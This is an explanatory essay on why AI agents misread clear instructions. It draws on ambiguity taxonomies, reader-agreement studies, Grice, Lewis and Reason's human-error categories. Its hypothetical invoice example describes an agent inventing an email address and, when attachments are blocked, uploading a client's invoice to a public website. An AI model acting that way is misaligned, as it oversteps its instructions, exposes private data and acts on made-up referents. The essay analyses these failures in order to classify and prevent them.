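# When AI agents misread clear instructions: errors that ambiguity taxonomies do not cover

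## Instructions to agents and the categories of ambiguity

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and carries them out through other software. People direct agents in ordinary language, which is often ambiguous, meaning that a reader can reasonably take the same words in more than one way. Requirements engineers, who specify what software must do before programmers build it, have long sorted ambiguous wording into types, and researchers now apply those types to instructions for AI. But agents also make mistakes on instructions that people find perfectly clear. An agent may follow the wording so closely that it fails to do what the person wanted, or write to an address that does not exist. The usual fix for ambiguity is to rewrite the sentence, but it is not obvious how that would help when every human reader already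 understands it.

### How an instruction becomes an action

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any program the model can call, such as a file search or an email client. On each pass through the loop, the model receives text, called its context, and produces the next piece of text. The context contains the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the company that built the agent), descriptions of the tools, the user's message, the tools' results so far, and the earlier turns of the session.

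*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, separates an agent's model from its harness, the program that assembles the context and runs the loop. The same model can behave differently in two harnesses because it receives different text.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, since updated) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Every message in the context has a role that records whether it came from OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model, or a tool. Roles determine which instruction the model should follow when instructions conflict. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, and text returned by a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. To act, the model writes a message addressed to a tool. The tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs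 again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends the turn.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Email the March invoice to Dana as an attachment." The agent might search the files for "March invoice", get back a list of file names, and look up "Dana" in the address book. It then calls the email tool, which has one field for an address and another for a file, and neither field accepts a description. Before sending the email, the agent has to replace "Dana" with one exact address and "the March invoice" with one exact file, and the user may never see that step. OpenAI counts sending an email among the actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, so a wrong choice of address or file is usually hard to undo.

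Long sessions add another complication because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the limit, the application shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know what the model can still see. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model summarises the session and starts a new context with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that this process, called compaction, can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later, and these may include instructions given early in the session.

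### The types of ambiguity

The taxonomy that matters most here is from Berry, Kamsties and Krieger's handbook for people who write software requirements or legal contracts, *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (2003). The handbook takes four classes of ambiguity from linguistics (lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic) and discusses two more, software-engineering ambiguity and language error. *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement*, by Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues, later put all six in a single list. Vagueness and generality are closely related to the six classes but separate from them. The instructions in the table are invented.

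| Type | Source of the trouble | Instruction to an agent | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | "Check the charge on the new laptop." | The battery level, or the amount on the bill |
| Syntactic | The sentence has more than one grammatical structure | "Delete the folder with the script." | Delete the folder that contains the script, or use the script to delete the folder |
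| Semantic | The sentence has more than one logical form, though its words and grammar are clear | "Assign a reviewer to every report." | One reviewer for all the reports, or one for each |
| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on the context, and the context allows several | "Take the photos out of the old folders and delete them." | Delete the photos, or delete the folders |
| Software-engineering | Only a reader who knows the domain can see the other reading | "Restart the server if its load stays above 90 percent for a minute." | The average load over the minute, or the lowest |
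| Language error | A mistake in grammar, punctuation or word choice obscures the intention | "Only email the summary to Dana." | Email it to nobody else, or email it and do nothing more with it |
| Vagueness | There are borderline cases that no inquiry can settle | "Delete the large files." | No line separates large files from the rest |
| Generality | A word covers many specific cases without distinguishing them | "Book a seat on the 9:15 train." | Window or aisle; either satisfies the request |

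Lexical ambiguity covers homonyms, unrelated words that look alike (the bank of a river and the bank that holds money), and polysemy, where one word has related senses ("green" can mean a colour or unripe). Syntactic ambiguity often arises when a phrase can attach to more than one part of a sentence. In "The police shot the rioters with guns", either the police or the rioters may have had the guns. Semantic ambiguity usually concerns scope, or which quantifier governs which. Pragmatic ambiguity includes pronouns with two possible antecedents and words such as "here" and "now", whose meaning depends on the speaker's situation.

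Berry and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence can belong to several classes. In the handbook, they treat language error as a further kind of pragmatic ambiguity and exclude generality, reasoning that a general word seems ambiguous only relative to what the writer and reader expect.

Software-engineering ambiguity is the least linguistic of the six categories. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, retell an example from earlier work by Parnas, Asmis and Madey. A requirement called for pumps to shut off if the water in a tank stayed above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level over four seconds could be the mean, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. In a tank with large, fast waves, the surface keeps dipping below 100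 metres, so the water can rise dangerously high while the pumps keep running. Berry and colleagues admit that they read the requirement the same way, since nobody had told them about the waves. They call this habit unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind without noticing the others.

Such cases may be far more common than grammatical puzzles. Kamsties and colleagues report 4 linguistic ambiguities in a single requirements document and 54 that depended on knowledge of the project. They also cite psycholinguistic experiments in which people usually settle on one preferred reading once they take meaning and context into account. They therefore define a requirement as ambiguous if it has several interpretations *despite* the reader's knowledge of the context. Ambiguity in this sense depends on both the text and what the reader knows, and an agent's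 knowledge of the context comes largely from the text its harness has assembled.

Berry and colleagues also deliberately leave conversational implicature (what a speaker conveys without saying it) and speech acts (what a speaker does in saying something, such as requesting or promising) out of the handbook, because these do not concern contracts and requirements documents. That limit was sensible in 2003, but a chat message to an agent is much closer to conversation than to a contract, and much of what the user wants goes unsaid.

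*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the taxonomy to AI and shortens it further. Its test contains 1,304 programming tasks with ambiguous variants of four types: lexical, syntactic, semantic and vague. The paper leaves out pragmatic ambiguity because implied intentions rarely appear in a description of a single function. It counts a requirement as ambiguous only if two plausible interpretations lead to programs that give different outputs for at least one input. One example is "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", where "it" may be the sorted list or the original one. For the input 4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1, the first reading produces the unique numbers in ascending order, while the second doesn't specify an order. The paper classifies this as syntactic ambiguity, but the handbook classifies unclear pronouns as pragmatic. People who agree that a sentence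 is ambiguous may still disagree about its type, which matters when someone argues that an agent's error does or doesn't fit an existing category.

### Wording that misleads and details that are missing

The meaning of "vagueness" also varies between papers. Berry and colleagues call a requirement vague if it has borderline cases or if nobody can measure whether it has been met, as with "fast response time". Yang and colleagues use the word for a requirement that omits necessary details. Such an omission is better called underspecification, because the instruction lacks a detail that the task needs, even if every word in it is clear.

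Requirements engineers have argued for years over whether missing information is a kind of ambiguity, and Berry and colleagues conclude that "ambiguity is ambiguous". The handbook cites Gause and Weinberg, who count missing information and poor expression as the two sources of ambiguity. Their example is a request for something to protect a small group of people from a hostile environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle or a space station would do, because the request contains nothing about cost, size or materials. Other authors use "ambiguity" only for bad wording.

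Most work on agents distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification, though not always in the same way. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language itself, and underspecification as arising when a request and its context together do not determine which actions the user wants. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details removed, bases the distinction on what the agent can still achieve. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each of which could lead to a complete answer, while an underspecified one lacks critical information that the agent must obtain to solve the task. "Email the invoice to Dana" is ambiguous if there are invoices for March and April. "Email the March invoice" is underspecified because it names no recipient. The distinction is not sharp, since the first request could also be described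 as lacking a month.

Instructions are normally underspecified. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which annotators were given a complete instruction to convey through a chat window, and they conveyed all of it only 34 percent of the time. Detailed prompts also leave gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes a prompt for a travel adviser that fixes the task and the tone, forbids transactions, and tells the model to clear up ambiguity, but leaves open whether the adviser should warn about bad weather or mention visas. Nobody could write down everything, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in details themselves while controlling side effects in the real world.

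Huang and colleagues measured how ambiguous or missing information affects agents' success. They took 48 tasks with complete instructions and wrote six variants of each, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In one task, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary in one variant (an ambiguous goal) and a request that named the file but no result in another (a missing goal). Five models in four harnesses attempted all seven versions of each task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and kept to its rules.

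With complete instructions, 76.5 percent of runs succeeded. Ambiguous information lowered that rate, and missing information lowered it further. The rate was 25.0 percent with an ambiguous goal and 12.5 percent with a missing one. For context, the corresponding rates were 27.8 and 19.4 percent, and for constraints, 33.7 and 0 percent.

These rates do not measure misreadings. Agents that asked a question got no reply, so a sensible question could leave the task unfinished and make the run a failure. The zero is even weaker evidence of misreading. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the task in 77.5 percent of runs, as often as with complete instructions. Every one of those runs broke a rule from the full version of the task, but the agents had not been given that rule and so could not have misread it.

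### One instruction and five ways to get it wrong

In the March invoice example, suppose the address book lists two people called Dana, one at the client's firm and one in the user's own accounts department, and nothing in the session shows which one the user means. The words looked clear until the agent opened the address book. Lawyers call this a latent ambiguity. Berry and colleagues quote the classic case from a legal dictionary, in which a plain description of a piece of property turns out to fit two. The Dana case is closest to pragmatic ambiguity among the six types. A human assistant would not know which Dana the user meant either, and would ask.

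If there is only one Dana, the instruction is clear, in the sense that human readers with the same context would all read it the same way. An agent misreads the instruction if it acts on an interpretation that those readers would reject. The agent can still make four kinds of error.

The folder contains a file called "March invoice", marked DRAFT across the top, and another called "March invoice final". The agent sends the draft because its name matches the instruction word for word. This is over-literal compliance, which means doing what the words say while missing what any human reader would take them to mean. The *Model Spec* of 2025 already told models to look past literal wording to the intent behind it, and gave the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October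 2026, also calls for good judgment in situations that instructions do not explicitly address. A defender of the taxonomy could argue that "the March invoice" is ambiguous because two files fit the phrase. If so, the ambiguity is what requirements engineers call innocuous, meaning that everyone resolves it the same way, rather than nocuous, meaning that readers resolve it differently.

In another version, the address book has no Dana. The agent puts "dana@" in front of the client's web domain and sends the invoice there. This address is an invented referent, which is a file, person, identifier or tool that the agent treats as real though nothing in its context supports it. The instruction is underspecified because the address is missing. This explains why the agent had to look for an address, but not why it made one up when it could have reported that it found no Dana.

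Or the address is there, but the mail server blocks attachments, so the agent uploads the invoice to a public website and emails Dana the link. The user asked for an attachment, and now anyone with the link can read the client's bill. This error arises under goal pressure, the conflict an agent faces when it cannot finish its task within the rules it was given. It is also the hardest of the four to classify, because the email doesn't show how the agent interpreted the instruction. The error is a misreading if the agent came to treat "as an attachment" as a loose preference, and a violation if it understood the phrase and sent a link anyway.

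Finally, suppose the user and the agent spent the morning correcting the February invoice, so its file name appears dozens of times in the context. When the user then asks for the March invoice, the agent attaches February's. This is context interference, in which earlier material in the session affects how the agent handles the current instruction. The opposite problem is context loss, in which the agent no longer has earlier material it needs. If the user said at nine o'clock that all invoices must go out with a copy to the bookkeeper, and compaction dropped that sentence at eleven, the agent will send the right file to the right Dana but won't copy the bookkeeper.

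Human readers saw only one meaning in "Email the March invoice to Dana as an attachment," so in these four cases there was no second reading for a rewording to remove. Researchers disagree about whether such errors need their own categories. How large a share of agents' failures at requested tasks does ambiguous wording explain?

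## How researchers test whether readers agree on an instruction

The errors with the March invoice count as misreadings only if human readers would all have understood the request the same way. A reader may assume this but can't easily check it alone, because a person who has settled on one reading of a sentence usually doesn't know that someone else has settled on another. Requirements engineers therefore ask a group of people separately what a sentence means and count the answers.

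### Collecting and counting readings

The method goes back to a 2006 paper by Francis Chantree and three colleagues. *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Chantree's 2007 doctoral thesis, describes it in detail. The researchers tested phrases containing "and" or "or" in which another word may apply to one part or to both. For example, "security and privacy requirements" may mean requirements for both security and privacy, or security itself and requirements for privacy. Seventeen academics with a background in computing judged each phrase. They could choose either reading, or answer that the phrase was ambiguous enough to cause misunderstanding. They did not see one another's answers, the researchers' opinions, or the text around the phrase. Chantree called the ambiguity innocuous if the judges largely agreed on a reading, and left the phrase alone; otherwise he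 called it nocuous, meaning that someone needed to rewrite the phrase.

Chantree used seventeen judges to allow for careless answers. In a pilot study, seldom more than two judges per item seemed to have answered without thinking. If eleven people chose between two readings by tossing coins, the chance that two or fewer would choose the wrong one is 67 in 2,048, or about 3 percent, so eleven judges are enough to make pure guesswork unlikely. About a third of the pilot answers were "ambiguous", which doesn't show which reading a judge prefers, so Chantree multiplied eleven by one and a half and rounded up.

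The 2006 paper used a fixed rule. A phrase was nocuous if "ambiguous" was the most common answer, or if the judges who chose a reading were more divided than the average for the whole set. The second condition is awkward because the verdict on one phrase depends on which other phrases are in the set. The thesis adds a threshold that the user can adjust, and *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) defines it exactly. The certainty of a reading is its share of all the judgements. An ambiguity is innocuous if one reading's certainty is greater than the threshold, and nocuous otherwise. The threshold has to be above 0.5 so that two readings can't both pass.

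Suppose ten people read "Take the photos out of the old folders and delete them." Eight think "them" means the photos and two think it means the folders, so the certainty of the first reading is 0.8. The ambiguity is innocuous at a lenient threshold of 0.7 but nocuous at a strict threshold of 0.9, so the result depends on how much disagreement the tester will accept. Chantree recommends a high threshold for safety-critical systems and a lower one for informal specifications that people will discuss before acting on them. An instruction to an agent that can delete files seems closer to the safety-critical case.

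At a threshold of 0.8, the photo instruction fails under the 2011 definition, because 0.8 is not greater than 0.8. It would pass under Chantree's description of the threshold as the minimum certainty required. Ties like this are common with ten or fifteen readers, so anyone who uses the method needs to state how they treat them.

Counting or dropping the "ambiguous" answers can also change the verdict. For "security and privacy requirements", twelve judges chose the reading that covers both, one chose the other reading, and four answered "ambiguous". The certainty is 12 out of 17, or 71 percent. One variant of Chantree's method drops the "ambiguous" answers, which raises the certainty to 12 out of 13, or 92 percent. At a threshold of 0.8, the phrase passes only if those answers are dropped. With agents, the equivalent answer is "I would ask before doing anything". It should probably count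 against a consensus, because readers who would act and readers who would ask disagree about whether the instruction was clear.

Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010), in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, extended the method from "and" and "or" to pronouns. They asked 38 computing professionals what 200 pronouns in requirements documents referred to, and at least 13 people judged each pronoun. All 13 judges agreed on what "it" referred to in "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse." The judges split seven to six over "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", where "it" can be the schema or the system behaviour.

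How often readers agreed depends heavily on the threshold. In the 2010 data, 137 of the 200 pronouns had a clear winner at 0.7, 107 at 0.8, 77 at 0.9 and 41 at 1.0. (Taken literally, the rule would reject even a unanimous verdict at 1.0, so the researchers must have accepted scores equal to the threshold there.) Depending on the threshold, readers could therefore be said to agree on about two thirds of the pronouns or about a fifth. In the 2011 paper, Yang and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, because judges make mistakes and a single mistake shouldn't make a sentence fail the test.

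Both papers also describe software trained to predict where readers would disagree, which would remove the need to ask them. It worked moderately well for "and" and "or". For pronouns, only 30 to 60 percent of the cases the software flagged as nocuous really were, depending on the threshold.

### How the choice of readers affects the result

Yang and colleagues treat ambiguity as depending on both the text and the group of people reading it. Customers and programmers who know the same field may all read a requirement the same way, while a translator working on the user manual reads it differently.

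*The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) describes what looks like an example of this. Ribeiro searched three specifications from one company, 277 pages in all, for ambiguities that had survived repeated reviews. The search covered types that people tend to resolve without noticing, and it found 18 cases, about one for every 15 pages. In 11 cases, a word such as "this" could refer to more than one thing. Ribeiro then asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the cases most likely to have caused damage, but there was time for only four in total. The engineers hadn't noticed any of these ambiguities, knew of no harm from them, and said that everyone on the team had understood the wording the same way. One of the four had five possible readings. Ribeiro, who did not know the business, was surprised that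 the teams had agreed.

Ribeiro and Berry (2020) conclude in the journal version, *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everyone to the same reading. They chose their cases hoping to overturn two earlier studies that found ambiguities harmless, so their failure to find any damage carries some weight. But four cases from one company are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Nobody asked the team members separately what they had understood, and the evidence that they agreed comes from what their chiefs remembered after the software was finished.

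A study of a legal text seems to show the opposite. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues asked 17 graduate students, who had learned six types of ambiguity, to mark every case they could find in 104 lines of American regulation on electronic health records. The students marked an average of 33.47 cases each in 50 minutes, but they barely agreed on which paragraphs were ambiguous at all. Their agreement was 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training also seemed to affect which types they marked. Students interested in policy or business marked 4.4 times as many words with several meanings as the technologists did, while the technologists marked 1.8 times as many incomplete statements.

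One student marked "time" as ambiguous in a rule about logging users off after "a predetermined time of inactivity", since it could mean a duration or a time of day. An engineer would be unlikely to build the second version. The students were looking for possible readings of a sentence, and Massey and colleagues did not ask which one they would act on. They also did not separate nocuous from innocuous ambiguity, because that would have taken legal knowledge the students weren't assumed to have. So the study doesn't contradict Ribeiro's. It does suggest that asking readers of an agent's instructions "What would you do?" is better than asking "Is this instruction ambiguous?", since people who look for ambiguity will find plenty.

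Recruiting readers with different backgrounds is slow, so Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, try to simulate them with collections of Wikipedia pages. A language model first writes a question about each unclear term in a requirement, such as how often "regular" reports should appear. If the rest of the specification answers every question, the requirement counts as unambiguous. Otherwise, the program searches three collections that stand in for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. For a road-weather system, the collections held 99, 5,385 and 31,774 pages.

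The program takes the three most relevant passages from each collection and forms all 27 trios that contain one passage from each. If all three passages in at least one trio are similar enough to one another, the program treats the requirement as unambiguous. Otherwise it reports a pragmatic ambiguity.

People only provided the correct answers. Two transport experts labelled 288 requirements from two specifications and found 76 ambiguous, with a third expert settling disagreements. The experts were given GPT-4's interpretations as guidance, so their labels were not fully independent of a model. With the best of the four language models tested, the program's recall averaged about 0.75 across ambiguous and unambiguous requirements. That may be good enough to help an analyst decide what to look at first, but similarity between the retrieved passages is weak evidence that people would agree on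 what a requirement means. For example, the program missed an ambiguity in "The Clarus system shall be able to detect data submission errors" because the passages it retrieved were vague in similar ways.

### A reader test for agents

Chantree's method needs some changes before it can show whether an agent misread an instruction. The researcher would save the agent's whole context from just before the action in question. A group of people would each read it and write down what they would do next, which could be to ask a question. The researcher would compare the agent's action with theirs only after they had all answered.

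Readers should answer in their own words. Chantree and Yang could list the possible readings for their judges because a pronoun has only a few candidates. With an agent, a list would have to include what the agent did, which might suggest that reading to people who would not have thought of it. Someone then has to group the answers. A sensible rule is to group answers that lead to the same action, which is close to the rule *Clarity Is Not Assumed* applies to programs.

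The table applies the test to the invoice example, with invented answers from ten readers and a threshold of 0.8.

| What the agent saw | What ten readers would do | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft invoice and a final one | Nine send the final invoice, one asks | Sent the draft | Misreading |
| Two people called Dana | Six ask, three choose the client, one chooses the colleague | Emailed the client | Nocuous ambiguity |
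| Two people called Dana | The same | Made up a third address | Nocuous ambiguity, but it doesn't explain the action |
| No Dana | All ten report that there is no address | Made up an address | Misreading |

The third row shows why it is useful to record readers' interpretations as well as how much they agree. The instruction was ambiguous, and rewording it might have prevented the error, but no reader took it to mean an address that wasn't in the address book.

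The test can't settle every case. When the mail server blocks attachments, all ten readers may say they would have stopped and told the user, but their agreement doesn't show whether the agent misread the instruction or violated it by using a public link. Ten readers is also a small sample. If eight of ten agree, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the wider population who would agree runs from about 49 to 94 percent.

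No published study appears to have tested agents' failures in this way. Huang and colleagues checked agents' actions against complete versions of the tasks, which show what the researchers intended but not what other people would have understood. Researchers studying real coding sessions have judged clarity in other ways.

Researchers who run the test have to account for hindsight. A reader who knows that an agent deleted the wrong folder may decide, partly because of that outcome, that the instruction was very vague or that its meaning was obvious. Researchers should therefore not tell readers what the agent did or that anything went wrong, and should include some sessions that ended well. If an incident made the news, they would also have to change names and details so that readers don't recognise it.

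Researchers have to decide whose reading counts, because readers differ in what they already know. The user's colleagues may all know that "the client folder" means a particular shared drive, while an outsider with the same text as the agent has to guess. Researchers can ask both groups. If the colleagues agree and the outsiders don't, the agent lacked knowledge that the user took for granted, and calling its guess a misreading would be unfair. If both groups agree on one reading and the agent did something else, the case for a misreading is much stronger.

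The length of an agent's context may be the hardest problem. Yang and colleagues showed their judges a sentence or two and admit that the missing context was a weakness. An agent's context can run to 100,000 words, which would take a person about seven hours to read. To shorten it, researchers must decide in advance which parts matter, and they may remove what misled the agent. For the February invoice, a short extract would leave out most of the morning's work on February, and any reader would then pick March without hesitation. Researchers could instead give readers the whole session in searchable form and record which parts they open. If the agent had lost an early instruction when its harness summarised the session, one group of readers would need the summary and another the full text, because the two groups might reasonably do different things.

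## Arguments for and against new categories

A reader test can show that an agent misread a clear instruction, but not what kind of error it made. Researchers could classify these errors by broadening the ambiguity taxonomy, adding categories for faults in the agent's reading, or borrowing the categories psychologists use for human error. They could also argue that some of these errors aren't misreadings.

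### Stretching the taxonomy

Pragmatic ambiguity already covers meaning that depends on context, and context matters in all the invoice errors. Requirements engineers also measure ambiguity relative to a group of readers, so a defender of the taxonomy can add the agent to the group. If people take "the March invoice" to mean the final version and the agent takes it to mean the draft, readers disagree about the phrase, which makes it ambiguous.

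*Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, by Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, provides a theory for this view. It describes interpretation as two mappings, one from the text to its grammatical structure and another from that structure to a meaning. The second mapping can differ between readers, even for a programming language, because the official rules are often too complex for anyone to hold in mind. The paper therefore judges the effects of ambiguity by how a reader interprets a requirement, whatever its official meaning. On this account, an agent that gives a plain sentence an odd meaning has an imperfect mapping, as other readers can.

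The framework also separates two kinds of missing detail. Abstraction omits a detail that doesn't matter, while absence omits one the reader will need. One example is "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month." The writer may not care whether a month has 30 or 31 days, so a programmer can choose. But the sentence also omits the notification's text, which the programmer has to find out. Dana's address is an absence, because only one address is right. An agent that makes one up treats it as an abstraction, as if any plausible address would do.

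Gervasi and colleagues also ask whether the writer and the reader notice an ambiguity. If both notice it, the reader can safely choose any meaning. If only the writer notices, the reader may build something needlessly exact. If only the reader notices, they may build the wrong thing because they think every meaning is acceptable when the writer had only one in mind. If neither notices, the result is right only by luck. An agent that finds two people called Dana and picks one, assuming either will do, is an example of the third case. But all four cases require an instruction with more than one meaning, so none applies when there is only one Dana and every human reader would send the final invoice.

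A wider definition of ambiguity removes that limit. *Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) counts an ambiguity whenever an analyst can't give a customer's words any meaning, or gives them one the customer did not intend. Ferrari held 34 interviews with 18 people about software they wanted, and the team collected 232 remarks that had struck him as ambiguous. The usual lexical, syntactic and semantic clues accounted for very few of them. Most depended on context, especially what the analyst already had in mind.

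In their model, the analyst interprets a remark and checks whether the interpretation fits what he knows about the customer's goals and field. If a wrong interpretation passes the check, he carries on without noticing the mistake. They call this incorrect disambiguation, which is a fairly good description of what happens when the agent attaches February's invoice. The study is exploratory, and one analyst's impressions determined which remarks it included.

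This definition is so wide that every misreading counts as an ambiguity. "The agent sent the wrong file because the instruction was ambiguous" then means only that the agent took the instruction in a way the user did not intend. Gervasi and colleagues, who include two of the interview study's three authors, make a similar complaint about an older definition that explained ambiguity in terms of misunderstanding. They call it shallow and circular. Ferrari and colleagues had a good reason to define ambiguity broadly, since any gap in understanding could reveal something the customer had left unsaid, but someone trying to explain why an agent failed needs a narrower term.

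Counting the agent as a reader doesn't help much either. If ten people choose the final invoice and the agent chooses the draft, the human reading has a certainty of 10 out of 11, or about 0.91. That passes even a strict threshold of 0.9, so the ambiguity remains innocuous. If a researcher runs the agent a hundred times and it chooses the draft every time, agreement is perfect and the instruction counts as clear, although every run was wrong. The misreading shows up only when the researcher compares people and agents as separate groups. Both groups read the same sentence, so the difference must come from the readers.

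### Looking for the cause in the reader

If an error comes from the agent rather than the instruction's wording, categories of wording will not cover it, and rewriting the instruction may not help. The philosophy of language offers a way to describe what the agent should have done.

Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how people convey more than their words literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which involves giving enough information but not too much, having evidence for it, staying relevant and being clear. They then work out what a cooperative speaker must have meant, which Grice called an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* uses the example "Could you close the door?" Answering "yes" and leaving the door open would be over-literal compliance. Grice applied the same idea to practical work, where someone who needs four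 screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

According to Grice, a listener draws on five things: the words and what they refer to, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both people have access to all of this. In the invoice example, the draft's filename matches the user's words more closely, but businesses don't normally bill clients with drafts, and the user can expect the agent to know that. The agent should therefore send the final version. It could fail because it never opened the files, or because it read the word DRAFT and drew no conclusion from it. These failures need different fixes, and neither involves a second meaning of the sentence.

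Grice also gives a reason not to call this ambiguity. "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that the woman isn't X's wife or mother. Grice didn't think "a woman" needed a special sense to explain this, because listeners can infer it from what a cooperative speaker would have specified. Likewise, "the March invoice" doesn't need a second sense, "the final version". The user can also cancel the suggestion that they want the final version by adding, "The draft is fine."

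Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects that theories like Grice's rest on assumptions about people that fit language models poorly, and prefers theories based on probability. This is a fair warning against assuming that a model reasons the way a person does. But Grice did not require listeners to reason step by step either. They can grasp an implicature by intuition, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. His theory can therefore be used to work out what an agent should have concluded, without describing how the model works. Gvoždiak also mentions pragmatics' reputation as a "wastebasket" for whatever syntax and semantics can't explain, and putting all the invoice errors under pragmatic ambiguity would use it that way.

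*Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis 1979) bears on the case of the invented address. When someone says "All Fred's children are asleep," listeners who knew nothing about Fred's family normally accept that he has children, unless somebody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. "Email the March invoice to Dana" likewise presupposes a Dana whom the agent can reach, and the agent can reasonably start from that assumption. But while people may fill a gap in what they know, *Lewis*, an MIT course handout, questions whether they will give up something they already believe. Once the address book has returned no Dana, the agent has evidence against the assumption and should object, as a person would.

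Another of Lewis's examples concerns two people planning a theft. One says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." If nobody has mentioned a car before, the remark can add one to the plan, but the speaker takes for granted that the building already has a side gate. Instructions to agents contain both kinds of reference. If the user asks for a copy in "the sent invoices folder" and no such folder exists, the agent can usually create it. But Dana's address has to exist already, so the agent needs to find it rather than make one up.

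Lewis also partly explains why an agent might choose the February invoice. He imagines people in a room with a cat called Bruce, talking about another cat, Albert, who lives in New Zealand. After enough talk about Albert, "the cat" means Albert, because such a phrase refers to the most prominent thing that fits it. If the user spent the morning on February's invoice and then wrote "Send Dana the invoice," even a person might well send February's, because the request would have an ordinary pragmatic ambiguity. But February's invoice doesn't fit the words "the March invoice", however prominent it has become.

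These theories give good reasons to describe what went wrong in the reader, but the claim about rewriting is weaker. Rewriting the instruction as "Email the file called 'March invoice final' to Dana" might stop the agent from sending the draft, even though no human reader needed the extra words. A successful rewrite therefore doesn't prove that the original was ambiguous. Experiments are needed to measure how often rewriting works.

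Many categories for agents' errors also exist already. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews 27 papers and merges their more than sixty named categories into six groups. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists ten types of failure, including "Instruction Unfollowing", "Wrong Context" and "Context Miss". These three types already describe the agent rather than the wording of the instruction, but such lists don't always separate the two. *TRAIL* (2025), another taxonomy, puts misunderstandings of a task under one heading, whether they come from ambiguous prompts, unclear instructions, or the model's inability to tell instructions from data. An engineer who finds a failure under that heading still doesn't know whether to rewrite the prompt or repair the agent.

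### Borrowing from the study of human error

Psychologists faced a similar problem in classifying human errors, such as pouring orange juice into a coffee cup or driving home when you meant to go to the shop. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by intention. A slip is a sound plan carried out wrongly, a lapse is forgetting part of the plan, and a mistake is carrying out an inadequate plan as intended. Violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, form a separate class. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 incidents and subdivided slips by their likely mechanism.

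The table matches the invoice errors to these categories. Most of the human examples are Reason's or Norman's.

| Agent's error | Closest human category | Human example | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the draft | Mistake: a good rule in the wrong case | A doctor takes a child's meningitis for flu during an epidemic | The doctor misjudged an illness, while the agent misjudged what another person wanted |
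| Makes up an address | Slip: acting on a situation that doesn't exist | A man reaches up to remove glasses he isn't wearing | His fingers close on nothing, but the mail server may accept the address |
| Uploads the invoice to a public website | Violation, or mistake | A worker skips a step in a safety procedure | The upload looks the same whether or not the agent understood the rule |
| Sends February's invoice | Slip: a recent activity intrudes | Someone counting copies says "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards | Distraction helps to explain the human slip, but an agent has no outside worries |
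| Forgets to copy in the bookkeeper | Lapse | A man stares into the fridge, wondering why he opened it | A reminder may bring back his intention, but compaction may have removed the agent's instruction altogether |

The February invoice best fits Reason's account of strong habits, to which he attributes about 40 percent of absent-minded slips. In these slips, a person carries out a familiar sequence from another activity, usually a recent and frequent one that involves similar objects. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. The agent's error has the same features, because it had spent the morning on February's invoice, using the same folder and tools and a similar file name.

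Reason's general rule also fits the made-up address. When the mind lacks something it needs to act correctly, it falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. Putting "dana@" in front of the client's domain is that kind of guess. These parallels suggest useful experiments, but they don't show that the causes are the same. Reason explains slips through limited attention, which a worry or a distraction can capture during a routine task. Only tests on models can show whether they have a comparable weakness when their context is long or repetitive.

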